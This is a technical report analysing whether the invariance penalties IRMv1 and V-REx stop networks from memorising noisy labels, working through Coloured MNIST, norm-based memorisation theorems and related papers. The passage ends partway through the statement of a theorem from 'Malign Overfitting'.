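# Invariance penalties and the memorisation of noisy labels

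## Label noise, environments and the claim about invariance penalties

Invariance penalties are terms added to a machine-learning model's training objective when the data come from several known sources, such as different cameras or countries. They penalise solutions that behave differently from one source to the next. They were originally meant to stop models from relying on coincidences, such as the green pasture behind most photographs of cows. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) claim that two of the best-known penalties, IRMv1 and V-REx, also discourage large networks from memorising wrong labels in the training set. A memorised label concerns one example in one source, so a penalty on whatever the sources do not share ought to discourage memorisation too.

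### Wrong labels and memorisation

The images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, can be sorted into class 0 (digits 0 to 4) and class 1 (digits 5 to 9). Label noise is then added by switching each training image's label to the other class with probability η, the label noise rate. At η = 0.25, about 250 of every 1,000 training images have the wrong label. Some 7s are now labelled class 0, and nothing in those images explains the label. Qiao and Low work with this uniform noise, where every image has the same chance of being mislabelled.

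A quarter of all labels is a lot to corrupt, and they concede that critics may find injected noise unrealistic. They answer that inputs often lack some of the information that determines the label, and that a model given such data is in much the same position as one given wrong labels.

For two classes, the network produces one number per image, the logit φ. The sigmoid function σ(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) turns it into a probability for class 1, so a large positive logit is a confident prediction of class 1 and a large negative logit is a confident prediction of class 0. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label in the training set. If a network has learned digit shapes, a mislabelled 7 therefore produces a large loss, which grows as the network becomes more confident about 7s.

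Training reduces the loss on a mislabelled image of a 7. The network cannot do this by changing how it classifies 7s in general, because most 7s are labelled correctly. It has to change its output for this one image, using details that no other 7 has, such as a stray pixel or an odd thickening of the stroke. Input details unrelated to the label are called nuisance features, and fitting a label through them is memorisation, because the fit does not carry over to new images. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, interpolates its training set.

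Large networks readily memorise noisy labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, replaced 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and trained an ordinary image network for 200 passes through the data. Its final error, measured against the corrupted labels, was 0.28%, and it rose only to 0.83% when 80% of the labels were corrupted. This memorisation made the network's predictions worse. With 50% of the labels corrupted, its error on clean test images rose from 18.8% at the best point of training to 44.6% at the end.

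### Two environments and a misleading colour

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured the grey MNIST digits red or green. The result, Coloured MNIST, has become the standard small example in this field. In the version that Qiao and Low describe, most 1s (class 1) in the training data are green and most 0s (class 0) are red. The training data is divided into two environments, which are known subsets, each collected under one set of conditions. Colour indicates the right class for 90% of the digits in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test environment the link reverses, and colour indicates the right class for only 10% of the digits.

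Colour is the spurious feature. It helps a model predict labels during training but badly hurts its predictions afterwards. The spurious correlation γ is the share of training examples on which colour indicates the right label. Digit shape is the invariant feature because its relation to the true class is the same in all three environments. The remaining pixel details are nuisance features.

The split into environments carries information that the pooled data lack. In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, and nothing suggests that it is unreliable. When the two parts are kept separate, colour is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, which shows that its relationship to the label is not stable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling data destroys this evidence, and that cutting one dataset into two random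 halves does not create it, because both halves follow the same distribution.

Domain generalisation is the attempt to use several environments to predict well in an unseen one. Its usual formal goal is a model *f* whose worst loss over all environments, seen and unseen, is as small as possible:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

Here $R_e(f)$ is the expected loss of *f* in environment *e*, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all environments. Nobody can compute this maximum from training data, so every method below uses a computable substitute.

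The effect of label noise depends on whether the labels are switched before or after the colour is added. Arjovsky and colleagues first switch a quarter of the labels and then choose the colour to match the switched label. In Qiao and Low's formal analysis, the colour is chosen to match the true label and the noise is added afterwards. Among 1,000 digits in the 90% environment, 250 would be mislabelled. If the colour is added last, about 225 of the 250 have a colour that agrees with their wrong label, so a simple colour rule fits them and few are left to memorise. If the noise is added last, only about 25 do, and neither shape nor colour helps to fit the other 225 (own arithmetic). The claim about memorisation applies best to the second case.

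### Ordinary training and the invariance penalties

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. In the form that Qiao and Low use for several environments, it minimises

$$\hat R^{\text{ERM}}(f) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \hat R_e(f), \qquad \hat R_e(f) = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde y_i\big)$$

The term $\ell$ is the loss on one example, whose training label $\tilde y_i$ may be wrong. $\hat R_e$ averages this loss over the $n_e$ examples of environment *e*, and the outer sum runs over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$. No term in the objective compares one environment with another.

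Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, adds such a comparison as a hard constraint. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w* on top, which turns the features into a prediction:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

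Minimising the sum keeps the loss low, as in ERM. The constraint admits only representations for which a single *w* is the best possible classifier in each environment separately, where $\bar w$ stands for the classifiers that *w* must match or beat. With the usual losses, this amounts to requiring that inputs with the same features have the same expected label in every environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' construction, colour fails this condition because a digit whose colour signals class 1 has that label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Shape meets the condition because the corresponding figure is 75% in both environments.

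The constraint is very hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues got around this in stages. They first turned the constraint into a penalty on the distance between *w* and each environment's best classifier, and found that this distance jumps abruptly at the very solution they wanted. They replaced it with a smooth measure of how far *w* is from satisfying the conditions for an optimum. A loophole remained: a model could shrink Φ and enlarge *w* by the same factor, which leaves every prediction as it was and drives the penalty to zero. So they froze *w* at the number 1 and let Φ produce the logits directly. The outcome is IRMv1:

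$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The first term is the ERM loss. The second is the squared gradient of the environment's loss with respect to the dummy scale *w*, taken at *w* = 1 and multiplied by the penalty weight λ. The gradient measures how quickly an environment's loss would change if all logits were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. If the loss would fall, the model is underconfident in that environment, and if it would rise, the model is overconfident. The penalty is zero only when the model is neither underconfident nor overconfident in any environment.

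That is a weaker requirement than the original constraint. A model that outputs a logit of zero for every image incurs no penalty, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, and only the first term of the objective rules it out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can differ surprisingly from IRM even in very simple environments. The claim about label noise concerns IRMv1, the version people use in practice.

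V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, comes from Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. It drops the division into representation and classifier and compares the losses themselves:

$$\min_{f} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(f) + \lambda \,\operatorname{Var}\big(\{R_e(f) : e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}\}\big)$$

The sum is again the ERM loss, and the variance term grows as the environments' average losses become more unequal. The method is ERM when λ = 0, and as λ goes to infinity, only the equality of these losses matters. A model can also equalise its losses by doing worse in the environments where it was doing best, and Krueger and colleagues think this sacrifice may be necessary for good prediction elsewhere.

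In a small calculation, both penalties work as intended. The calculation uses the construction of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which colour agrees with the training label for 90% of the digits in one environment and 80% in the other, while shape agrees for 75% in each. It compares a model that uses only colour with one that uses only shape. Each model outputs a logit of +*s* or −*s*, where *s* minimises its total loss over the two environments. If *p* is the share of an environment's digits on which the model's feature agrees with the training label, the IRMv1 gradient for that environment is *s*(σ(*s*) − *p*). The penalty weight is 1,000, and all figures are this report's own arithmetic.

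| Model | Loss, 90% environment | Loss, 80% environment | ERM total | IRMv1 total | V-REx total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 15.89 | 8.37 |
| Shape only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

ERM favours colour. The colour model uses one level of confidence, 85%, which is too low for one environment and too high for the other, and both penalties add to its loss because of this mismatch. Lowering its confidence would reduce the penalty, but its predictions would become almost uninformative. The lowest total of loss and penalty that a colour-only model can reach is about 1.39 under IRMv1 and about 1.34 under V-REx, and the shape model's total is lower in both cases. This calculation involves no memorisation, because the colour model gives every green digit the same output and the shape model does the same for every digit from 5 to 9, so neither can single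 out one mislabelled image. The second use of the penalties concerns networks that can single out individual images.

Two other methods serve as comparisons throughout. GroupDRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks, minimises the loss of the worst-off group or environment:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \hat R_e(f)$$

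It uses the environment labels but does not penalise memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues observe that a network with zero training loss on every example minimises both the worst-group and the average training loss.

Mixup, the method of Zhang and colleagues, averages two random training images, pixel by pixel, in a random proportion, and averages their labels in the same proportion. Qiao and Low class it with ERM because its objective does not explicitly penalise memorisation. Zhang and colleagues designed it partly to make memorisation harder, and with strong blending their network left most corrupted labels unlearnt. Both positions can be right if the protection comes from the blended data and depends on how strongly the images and labels are blended. But Zhang and colleagues' result means that Mixup is not a neutral baseline.

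### The claim in five premises

Qiao and Low's central idea is that noisy examples need memorising independently, so "each of such costly memorization is non-invariant across domains" and adds to the penalty. Showing that this leads to better predictions takes further steps. The full argument has five premises, although Qiao and Low don't divide it this way.

1. Wrong labels must be memorised one by one. No general rule yields the label of a mislabelled 7, so the network has to spend some of its capacity on that image alone. This fits uniform noise. It fits less well if the errors follow a pattern, for example if an annotator reads every 7 with a crossbar as a 2, because a pattern is something a network can learn as a rule.

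2. What the network memorises in one environment is of no use in another. The stray pixel that singles out a 7 in the 90% environment tells it nothing about the digits in the 80% environment.

3. The penalty rises when the network fits something that the environments do not share. This is less obvious than it sounds. Neither IRMv1 nor V-REx examines individual images. Each reduces an environment to one number, a gradient in the first case and an average loss in the second, and memorisation has to show up in that number to have any effect.

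4. The penalty is strong enough during training to stop memorisation. Whatever the penalty charges has to outweigh what the network gains by fitting the wrong label, and it has to do so at the stage when memorisation takes place. Much depends on λ, which Qiao and Low put above 100 for the models that perform well in practice.

5. Less memorisation gives better predictions in new environments. In the running example, a network that cannot memorise exceptions should have to rely more on shape, and so do better when the colours reverse.

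The premises can fail separately. For example, a penalty might suppress memorisation, as premises 1 to 4 require, but the fifth premise would still fail if the network kept using colour or would have used shape without the penalty.

Qiao and Low do not support all five premises equally. Their one theorem is about ERM and does not cover penalties. For a linear classifier with far more input dimensions than training examples, it gives a condition under which ordinary training favours the spurious feature over the invariant one. Label noise makes this condition easier to meet. The theorem bears on the first premise and part of the fifth. For IRMv1 and V-REx, they analyse the gradients to show how each penalty changes the direction and size of a training step compared with ERM. The IRMv1 analysis covers one example in one environment. They chose this approach over a proof about where training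 ends up, partly because the loss under a strong IRMv1 penalty tends to oscillate without settling. They label the last link a hypothesis, namely that training therefore preserves the patterns common to all environments and discards the memorised ones.

They are just as careful about the idea's practical value. They report in the abstract that the penalties outperform ERM on Coloured MNIST once there is enough label noise, but show no clear advantage on real images and text. In their discussion of limitations, they add that robustness to label noise does not necessarily mean that a network can learn the invariant features. If the network cannot extract those features from the images, invariance penalties are not guaranteed to beat ERM.

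## What memorising wrong labels costs, and why it favours spurious features

A network that memorises a mislabelled 7 has to adjust its weights for that one image. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the size of this adjustment. Qiao and Low use this calculation to show how label noise can lead ordinary training to rely on colour instead of shape.

### A linear classifier with spare dimensions

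In the model, each image is a list of *d* numbers in three blocks. A few numbers describe the invariant feature (shape), a few describe the spurious feature (colour), and the great majority are nuisance features, which are random numbers with variance σ². The classifier computes a score, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the sign of the score gives the class, +1 or −1. There are far more nuisance features than training examples, so some choice of weights fits every training label, however many are wrong.

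In fact many choices do, and training has to end up with one of them. The logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so gradient descent never stops enlarging them. But their direction settles down. By a theorem that Qiao and Low take from Soudry and colleagues (2018), it approaches the solution of

$$\min_{\mathbf w} \|\mathbf w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde y_i\,(\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

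The constraint requires every example to score at least 1 on the side of its training label. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier that satisfies this constraint with the smallest squared norm $\|\mathbf w\|^2$, the sum of the squared weights.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) had already used this tendency to explain why large models rely on spurious features. Memorising an example adds to the norm, and a classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority of examples that contradict it. In that explanation, the invariant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Qiao and Low instead assume that shape alone separates all images by their true class, and they put the noise in the labels.

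### The price of one memorised example

Two random lists with thousands of entries are nearly orthogonal: if you multiply them entry by entry and add up, the total is close to zero compared with their lengths. This makes memorisation possible. To memorise one image, gradient descent can add a small multiple β of that image's own nuisance features to the nuisance weights, with the sign of its training label. The image's score moves towards its label and the other scores barely change. For a whole set *S* of memorised images, the nuisance weights and their squared norm are

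$$\mathbf w_{\text{nui}} = \sum_{i \in S} \beta\, \tilde y_i\, \mathbf x^{(i)}_{\text{nui}}, \qquad \|\mathbf w_{\text{nui}}\|^2 \approx |S|\, \beta^2 d_{\text{nui}} \sigma^2$$

where $d_{\text{nui}}$ is the number of nuisance features. Because the lists are nearly orthogonal, their squared lengths simply add up, and each memorised image costs about $C = \beta^2 d_{\text{nui}} \sigma^2$. Qiao and Low show that the true cost is close to this average with high probability, and closer the more nuisance features there are.

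They leave β open, but it can be estimated roughly. Suppose the shape rule gives a mislabelled 7 a score of 1 for its true class. The nuisance weights must then supply a score of 2 in the other direction, which gives β = $2/(d_{\text{nui}}\sigma^2)$ and *C* = $4/(d_{\text{nui}}\sigma^2)$ (own arithmetic). Doubling the number of nuisance features halves *C*, so memorisation is easiest for inputs with a lot of irrelevant detail.

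### How noise erodes the advantage of shape

Qiao and Low compare two classifiers that fit every training label. Besides nuisance features, one uses only shape and the other only colour. Each has to memorise the training examples that its shape or colour rule misclassifies.

The shape classifier memorises all *nη* mislabelled digits among *n* examples. The colour classifier memorises the $n(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$ correctly labelled digits that have the unusual colour and the $n\gamma\eta$ mislabelled digits that have the usual colour. It doesn't need to memorise mislabelled digits in the unusual colour, because their colour predicts the wrong label they were given. The shape classifier therefore memorises $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ fewer examples than the colour classifier. The counts below are my own arithmetic from the paper's formulas, with *n* = 1,000 and γ = 0.99.

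| Label noise rate η | Shape classifier memorises | Colour classifier memorises | Saved by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 402 | 2 |

Without noise, the ten digits in the unusual colour are the only evidence against the colour rule. At η = 0.25, an average of 2.5 of them have wrong labels and so support the colour rule instead. Shape's advantage over colour halves, while the share of the data that each classifier must memorise rises from almost nothing to a quarter.

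Against this saving stands the size of the rule itself. Shape is usually harder to use than colour, and Qiao and Low assume that it needs weights at least as large. Their Theorem 4.2 puts the two together. With high probability the colour classifier's norm is no larger than the shape classifier's if

$$W_{\text{shape}} - W_{\text{colour}} \ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

Here $W_{\text{shape}}$ is the sum of the squared weights that the shape classifier puts on shape, and $W_{\text{colour}}$ is the sum of those that the colour classifier puts on colour. The left side is the extra squared weight that the shape rule needs, and the right side is the memorisation it avoids. The proof writes each classifier's squared norm as the size of its rule plus *C* times its number of exceptions, then subtracts one norm from the other. In the example above, the colour rule is favoured on clean data if $W_{\text{shape}}$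 exceeds $W_{\text{colour}}$ by at least 10*C*, but a difference of 5*C* is enough at 25% noise.

A stronger spurious correlation also reduces the number of memorised examples that shape saves, and as γ approaches 1 there are no exceptions left to tell colour from shape. More data increases the saving, from 5 examples to 50 when the dataset has 10,000 examples and the rates stay the same. Coloured MNIST has a weaker correlation, with an average γ of 0.85, so shape saves 150 memorised examples among 1,000 digits without noise and 75 at η = 0.25 (own arithmetic).

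A mislabelled digit in the usual colour is an exception to both rules, so only noise among the minority digits, whose colour contradicts their true class, affects the comparison. If 60% of the minority labels were wrong and all other labels were right, the shape classifier would have to memorise six out of every ten minority digits and the colour classifier only four. Training would then favour colour even if both rules were equally easy to learn (own arithmetic). *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests this kind of noise separately from uniform noise, at rates of up to 60% within minority subgroups. Uniform noise below 50% can reduce the shape classifier's advantage in memorisation but not reverse it.

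### The simulation

Qiao and Low checked the theory on artificial data with five invariant, five spurious and 3,000 nuisance features. They used 1,000 training examples and set γ = 0.99, so only about ten examples belonged to the minority. They trained a logistic regression with very weak regularisation and repeated each setting with several random seeds.

Without label noise, the classifier got almost all minority examples in the test set right, despite the 99% correlation. As the noise increased, its minority error rose steadily and much more than its majority error. More training data reduced all the errors, even with noisy labels. In a two-dimensional version, plotted for a single seed, the boundary between the classes tilted further towards the spurious feature as noise increased. When Qiao and Low used a random projection to mix the features, the results hardly changed, so they don't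 depend on shape and colour occupying separate inputs.

Qiao and Low also trained the two restricted classifiers and measured their norms. The spurious classifier had the larger norm on clean data but tended to have the smaller one as noise rose. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, which does not obviously explain it. The theorem requires one rule to need much more weight than the other at every noise rate below 50%, but neither should here, because the simulated invariant and spurious features have the same number of dimensions and the same variance. The rise in minority error is the firmer result. Qiao and Low suggest that it reflects a loss of effective minority examples, which fits the counts above.

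### Why unlimited data would solve the problem

The failure comes from the limited number of examples. With infinitely many, every 7 would appear with both labels in fixed proportions, so there would be no unique example to memorise. The best a model could do is split its probability between the two labels. Qiao and Low's Proposition C.6 shows that the expected gradient of the loss is zero when the model gives the true class a probability of 1 − η. At η = 0.25, a model that is 75% confident in the true class of every digit cannot lower its expected loss by changing its predictions.

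By Proposition C.7, a colour classifier also cannot be more accurate than this model. Measured against the noisy labels, the ideal classifier is wrong with probability η and the best colour classifier with probability $1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta$, which is never smaller as long as η is below one half. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.25, the error rates are 25.0% and 25.5%. On average, then, ordinary training still favours the right classifier despite the noisy labels. But in a finite training set, a large model can push its training error below 25% by memorising, and once it does, only half a percentage point separates the two rules.

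### What the theorem takes for granted

The fixed price *C* is a simplification. Both classifiers pay the same for each exception in the proof, and the price stays the same as noise increases. Really, a classifier whose rule often fails will put less weight on the rule and use nuisance features for every example, including the correctly labelled ones. This can be worked out exactly if the rule rests on a single feature with value +*a* or −*a* and the nuisance lists are perfectly orthogonal, each with squared length *L*. When the rule agrees with a share *p* of the training labels, the smallest possible squared norm is (own calculation)

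$$\frac{n}{L}\left[1-(2p-1)^2\,\frac{na^2}{na^2+L}\right]$$

For shape, $2p-1$ equals $1-2\eta$, and for colour it equals $(2\gamma-1)(1-2\eta)$. Noise therefore multiplies the difference between the two norms by $(1-2\eta)^2$. At η = 0.25 the advantage of shape falls to a quarter of its noise-free value, but no amount of noise below 50% turns it into a disadvantage. This simplified case supports the theorem's claim that noise weakens the preference for shape, but contradicts its suggestion that noise can reverse it. The reversal in the simulation must depend on something left out here, perhaps the variation within the features or the regularisation.

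Separability matters more in practice. If shape misclassifies a share δ of the correctly labelled digits, the shape rule needs to memorise $n(1-2\eta)(1-\gamma-\delta)$ fewer examples than the colour rule (own arithmetic). At γ = 0.99, a shape rule that misclassifies more than 1% of clean digits therefore needs more memorisation than the colour rule, with or without label noise. Qiao and Low accept that their analysis may not apply directly in such cases. They also doubt whether the invariant feature is always harder to learn. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature, gender, may well be harder to learn than hair colour.

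When its condition holds, the theorem rules out a classifier that relies purely on shape, but it does not show that ERM learns colour alone. Qiao and Low remark that a classifier using both colour and some shape can have a smaller norm than either of the two they compare. Only the simulation shows how much the final classifier relies on colour.

The proof covers only linear classifiers, but there is some evidence that deep networks behave similarly. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a result by Li and colleagues that the weights of a large network must move far from their random starting values to fit noisy labels. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looks for the parts of a network that memorise examples. Disturbing certain critical neurons sharply reduced accuracy on minority examples but hardly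 affected accuracy on majority examples, as one would expect if the network used a general rule for the majority and memorised the minority examples individually.

None of this carries over directly to the invariance penalties. The theorem measures memorisation by squared weights, which appear in neither IRMv1 nor V-REx, so memorisation that requires large weights need not increase either penalty. The inequality does show that a penalty would favour shape if it increased *C* for both classifiers, because that would increase the right side. At high noise rates it would have to increase *C* a great deal, because using shape then only slightly reduces the number of examples to memorise.

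### How memorised exceptions protect a spurious rule

A model that relies on colour must also memorise correctly labelled minority examples, and this alone can do harm. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar linear model without any wrong labels. Each input had one core feature that always indicated the class, one spurious feature that agreed with the class for 90% of the training examples, and random features specific to that example. The spurious feature was five times as strong as the core feature, so that the model learned it first.

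Without the example-specific features, ERM first learned the spurious rule and soon fitted the majority. The remaining loss came from the minority, and ERM could reduce it only by shifting weight to the core feature, so the model ended up classifying new minority examples correctly. With the example-specific features present, the model memorised the minority instead. Once the training loss had fallen to zero, shifting weight to the core feature could not reduce it further, and the model failed on new minority examples.

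Their Theorem 2.2 makes this precise for very weak regularisation and a growing number of examples. Without example-specific features, the classifier's predictions on new data converge to the true class, but with enough of these features and a sufficiently strong spurious feature, the predictions converge to the class that the spurious feature indicates. More data does not help here, unlike in Qiao and Low's simulation, because the theorem requires the number of example-specific features to grow with the data, so the classifier can always memorise the wrong labels.

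Bayat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which about 95% of the training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. They estimated each image's self-influence, which is how much more probability the model gives to the image's label when the image is in the training set than when it is left out. Under ERM, images of birds on the wrong background had higher scores, which suggests that the network had memorised more of them.

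Their remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses predictions from models that have not seen the image. Two auxiliary networks each train on one half of the data and predict the other half. MAT calibrates these held-out probabilities and adds their logarithms to the main model's logits during training. If the held-out probability of "water bird" is 0.1 for a water bird on land, a main model that gives every class equal logits starts with a loss of 2.30 on that image, compared with 0.11 on an image whose held-out probability for the correct class is 0.9 (own arithmetic). The added logarithms already account for the spurious rule, so the main model reduces its loss most by learning what the rule misses.

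Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI (logical relations between sentences) and CivilComments (toxic comments). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Only GroupDRO had group labels for the training data, but all three methods used group labels for model selection.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
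| CelebA | 47.2 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 69.5 | 73.8 | 74.0 |

MAT also lowered self-influence on Waterbirds and made it more even across the groups, though average accuracy dropped from 97.3% to 90.4%. Bayat and colleagues take the change in self-influence as evidence that less memorisation improves generalisation. But MAT also directs training towards the examples that the spurious rule gets wrong, which could improve minority accuracy by itself. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

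Label noise would be a problem for MAT because the auxiliary networks cannot distinguish a mislabelled land bird on land from a minority example. In both cases, their prediction contradicts the label. MAT would therefore raise the loss on the mislabelled image too, increasing the pressure to fit the wrong label. The four benchmark tests involved no added label noise, so they don't show how much harm this would do. An invariance penalty that discouraged memorisation without singling out such examples would avoid the problem.

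Bayat and colleagues did include noisy targets in a small regression task, where they trained a model to fit noisy points on a curve almost perfectly. With weak example-specific features, the model learned the true curve and used those features only to fit the remaining noise. Its fit had a sharp spike at each training point but was accurate in between. With features ten times as strong, it learned the curve only partly and memorised the rest. Bayat and colleagues connect this failure with a theorem by Wald and colleagues on the conflict between interpolation and invariance. With no example-specific features, the model had to bend the curve itself through every noisy point, and its predictions were useless elsewhere. Memorising noise is thus fairly harmless when the model has already learned the true rule, and preventing it should improve predictions mainly when the model would otherwise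 memorise examples instead of learning that rule.

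## Why a fully memorised training set can pass the invariance test

An invariance penalty can discourage memorisation only if memorisation makes the penalty larger. This third premise of the argument fails in the extreme case where a network has memorised every wrong label. The network's training loss is then close to zero in every environment, so the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are also close to zero.

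### Two meanings of consistency

People call a model consistent across environments when it uses a rule that holds in all of them, such as classifying digits by shape, or when one summary number, such as its average loss, is the same in each. Such a rule tends to produce equal numbers, but the numbers can also be equal without a shared rule.

Suppose two environments each contain 1,000 digits, with 250 mislabelled in each, and a network memorises all 500 wrong labels. The network fits every label in both environments, so the average losses are equal, even though the details it uses in one have nothing in common with those it uses in the other. The penalties depend only on each environment's average loss or gradient, so they can be small even though, as Qiao and Low correctly say, each memorised label is specific to one environment.

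The original IRM constraint, that one classifier must be the best possible in every environment, has the same weakness on a finite training set. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that the loss cannot fall below zero, so a classifier with zero loss in every environment meets the constraint whatever features it uses. They prove that any such model solves both IRM and IRMv1, and extend the result to V-REx.

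Arjovsky and colleagues noted that in the realisable case, where some model can predict every label correctly, the best invariant predictor has zero error in every environment. A network large enough to memorise its training labels makes any training set look realisable, so zero training error no longer identifies the invariant predictor.

### A path without any penalty

Complete memorisation would matter less if the penalty always rose on the way there. For IRMv1, it need not rise at all. Suppose that every logit has the same size *s*, and that the network's output agrees with the training label for a share *p* of the examples in each environment. The loss and the IRMv1 gradient of each environment are then (own arithmetic)

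$$R = p\ln(1+e^{-s}) + (1-p)\ln(1+e^{s}), \qquad \nabla_w R = s\,(\sigma(s) - p)$$

Here σ(*s*) is the network's confidence and *p* is its accuracy on the training labels. The gradient is zero whenever the two are equal. With 25% label noise, a network that classifies by shape and memorises nothing has *p* = 0.75, so its penalty is zero at *s* = ln 3, where its confidence is also 0.75. If it memorises half of the wrong labels, *p* rises to 0.875 and the penalty is zero at *s* = ln 7. The table continues this calculation.

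| Wrong labels memorised | Accuracy on training labels (*p*) | Logit size (*s*) | Loss per environment | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 1.95 | 0.377 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 96% | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | grows without limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

The loss falls from row to row while the penalty stays at zero, so each row has a lower total than the one above it. Increasing the penalty weight λ does not change this.

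The V-REx penalty is also zero in every row, because both environments have the same loss. It stays at zero as long as memorisation advances equally in the two environments, even if confidence doesn't match accuracy. Both penalties discourage uneven memorisation. If the network memorises half of the wrong labels in one environment and none in the other, and its confidence minimises its total loss, the losses are 0.39 and 0.57. At λ = 1,000, the V-REx penalty is 8.4 and the IRMv1 penalty is 16.8 (own arithmetic).

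Memorisation can also remove the penalty for relying on colour. In the earlier comparison at λ = 1,000, the IRMv1 total was 15.89 for the colour model and 1.12 for the shape model. If the colour model memorises all the digits that its rule gets wrong and gives every image a logit of size 10, its total drops to about 0.0005 (own arithmetic). Its loss is then almost zero in both environments, so the mismatch that led to the penalty has disappeared.

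Lin and colleagues saw the same thing in small networks trained on Coloured MNIST with ordinary ERM. They computed an invariance penalty at each step, without adding it to the loss, and measured how many test predictions depended on colour. Both quantities rose at first, as the network learned the colour rule. The dependence on colour then fell somewhat as the network learned to use shape, but levelled off at 60–70% of test images. The penalty kept falling and vanished once the network began to memorise the data. It vanished sooner in larger networks and with fewer training images.

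The equal-logit calculation ignores the fact that real networks give different images different logits. The IRMv1 gradient averages over all images, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others, which adds further solutions with zero penalty. The calculation also ignores how a network gets from one row to the next. When a network memorises a mislabelled image, that image's logit has to change sign, and the other logits have to shift slightly to keep the average gradient at zero. The network can avoid the IRMv1 penalty along the way, but only if its accuracy and confidence rise together. A network that memorises half of the wrong labels but keeps its logits at ln 3 lowers its loss per environment from 0.562 to 0.425, but at λ = 1,000 its penalty is 18.9 per environment (own arithmetic).

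### Malign overfitting

A memorising model with a zero penalty does not necessarily predict badly in new environments, but *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings a memorising model must predict badly there. The title plays on "benign overfitting", the common finding that large models fit their training data perfectly and still predict well on new data of the same kind.

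Their model has two classes, +1 and −1, and *d* inputs. Given the class *y*, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution:

$$\mathbf x \mid y \sim \mathcal N\big(y\,\boldsymbol\mu_c + \theta\, y\,\boldsymbol\mu_s,\ \tau^2 I\big)$$

The perpendicular vectors $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_s$ are the directions of the invariant and spurious features, and τ² is the variance of the random noise in each input. Environments differ only in θ, which lies between −1 and 1. The spurious feature indicates the right class at θ = 1, carries no information at θ = 0, and indicates the wrong class at θ = −1. The training data consist of $N_1$ examples from an environment with θ₁ = 1 and $N_2$ from one with another value θ₂, and each input has more dimensions than there are training examples. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate over all θ between −1 and 1.

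Wald and colleagues require an interpolating classifier to fit every training example with some margin. The margin is an example's distance from the boundary between the classes, measured relative to the typical length of an example. Their Theorem 1 applies to any sample sizes above 65, any required margin up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$, where *N* is the total number of examples, and any target error ε, provided that θ₂ is not too far below zero. For some choice of dimension, noise and signal strengths, three statements then hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

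1. A two-stage algorithm that does not always fit its training data finds a classifier with a robust error below ε.
2. Interpolation is easy. Multiplying each example by its label and averaging the results gives a classifier that fits the whole training set with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. If the directions of $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_s$ are random, any classifier learned from the data that fits all of it with the required margin has a robust error of at least one half.

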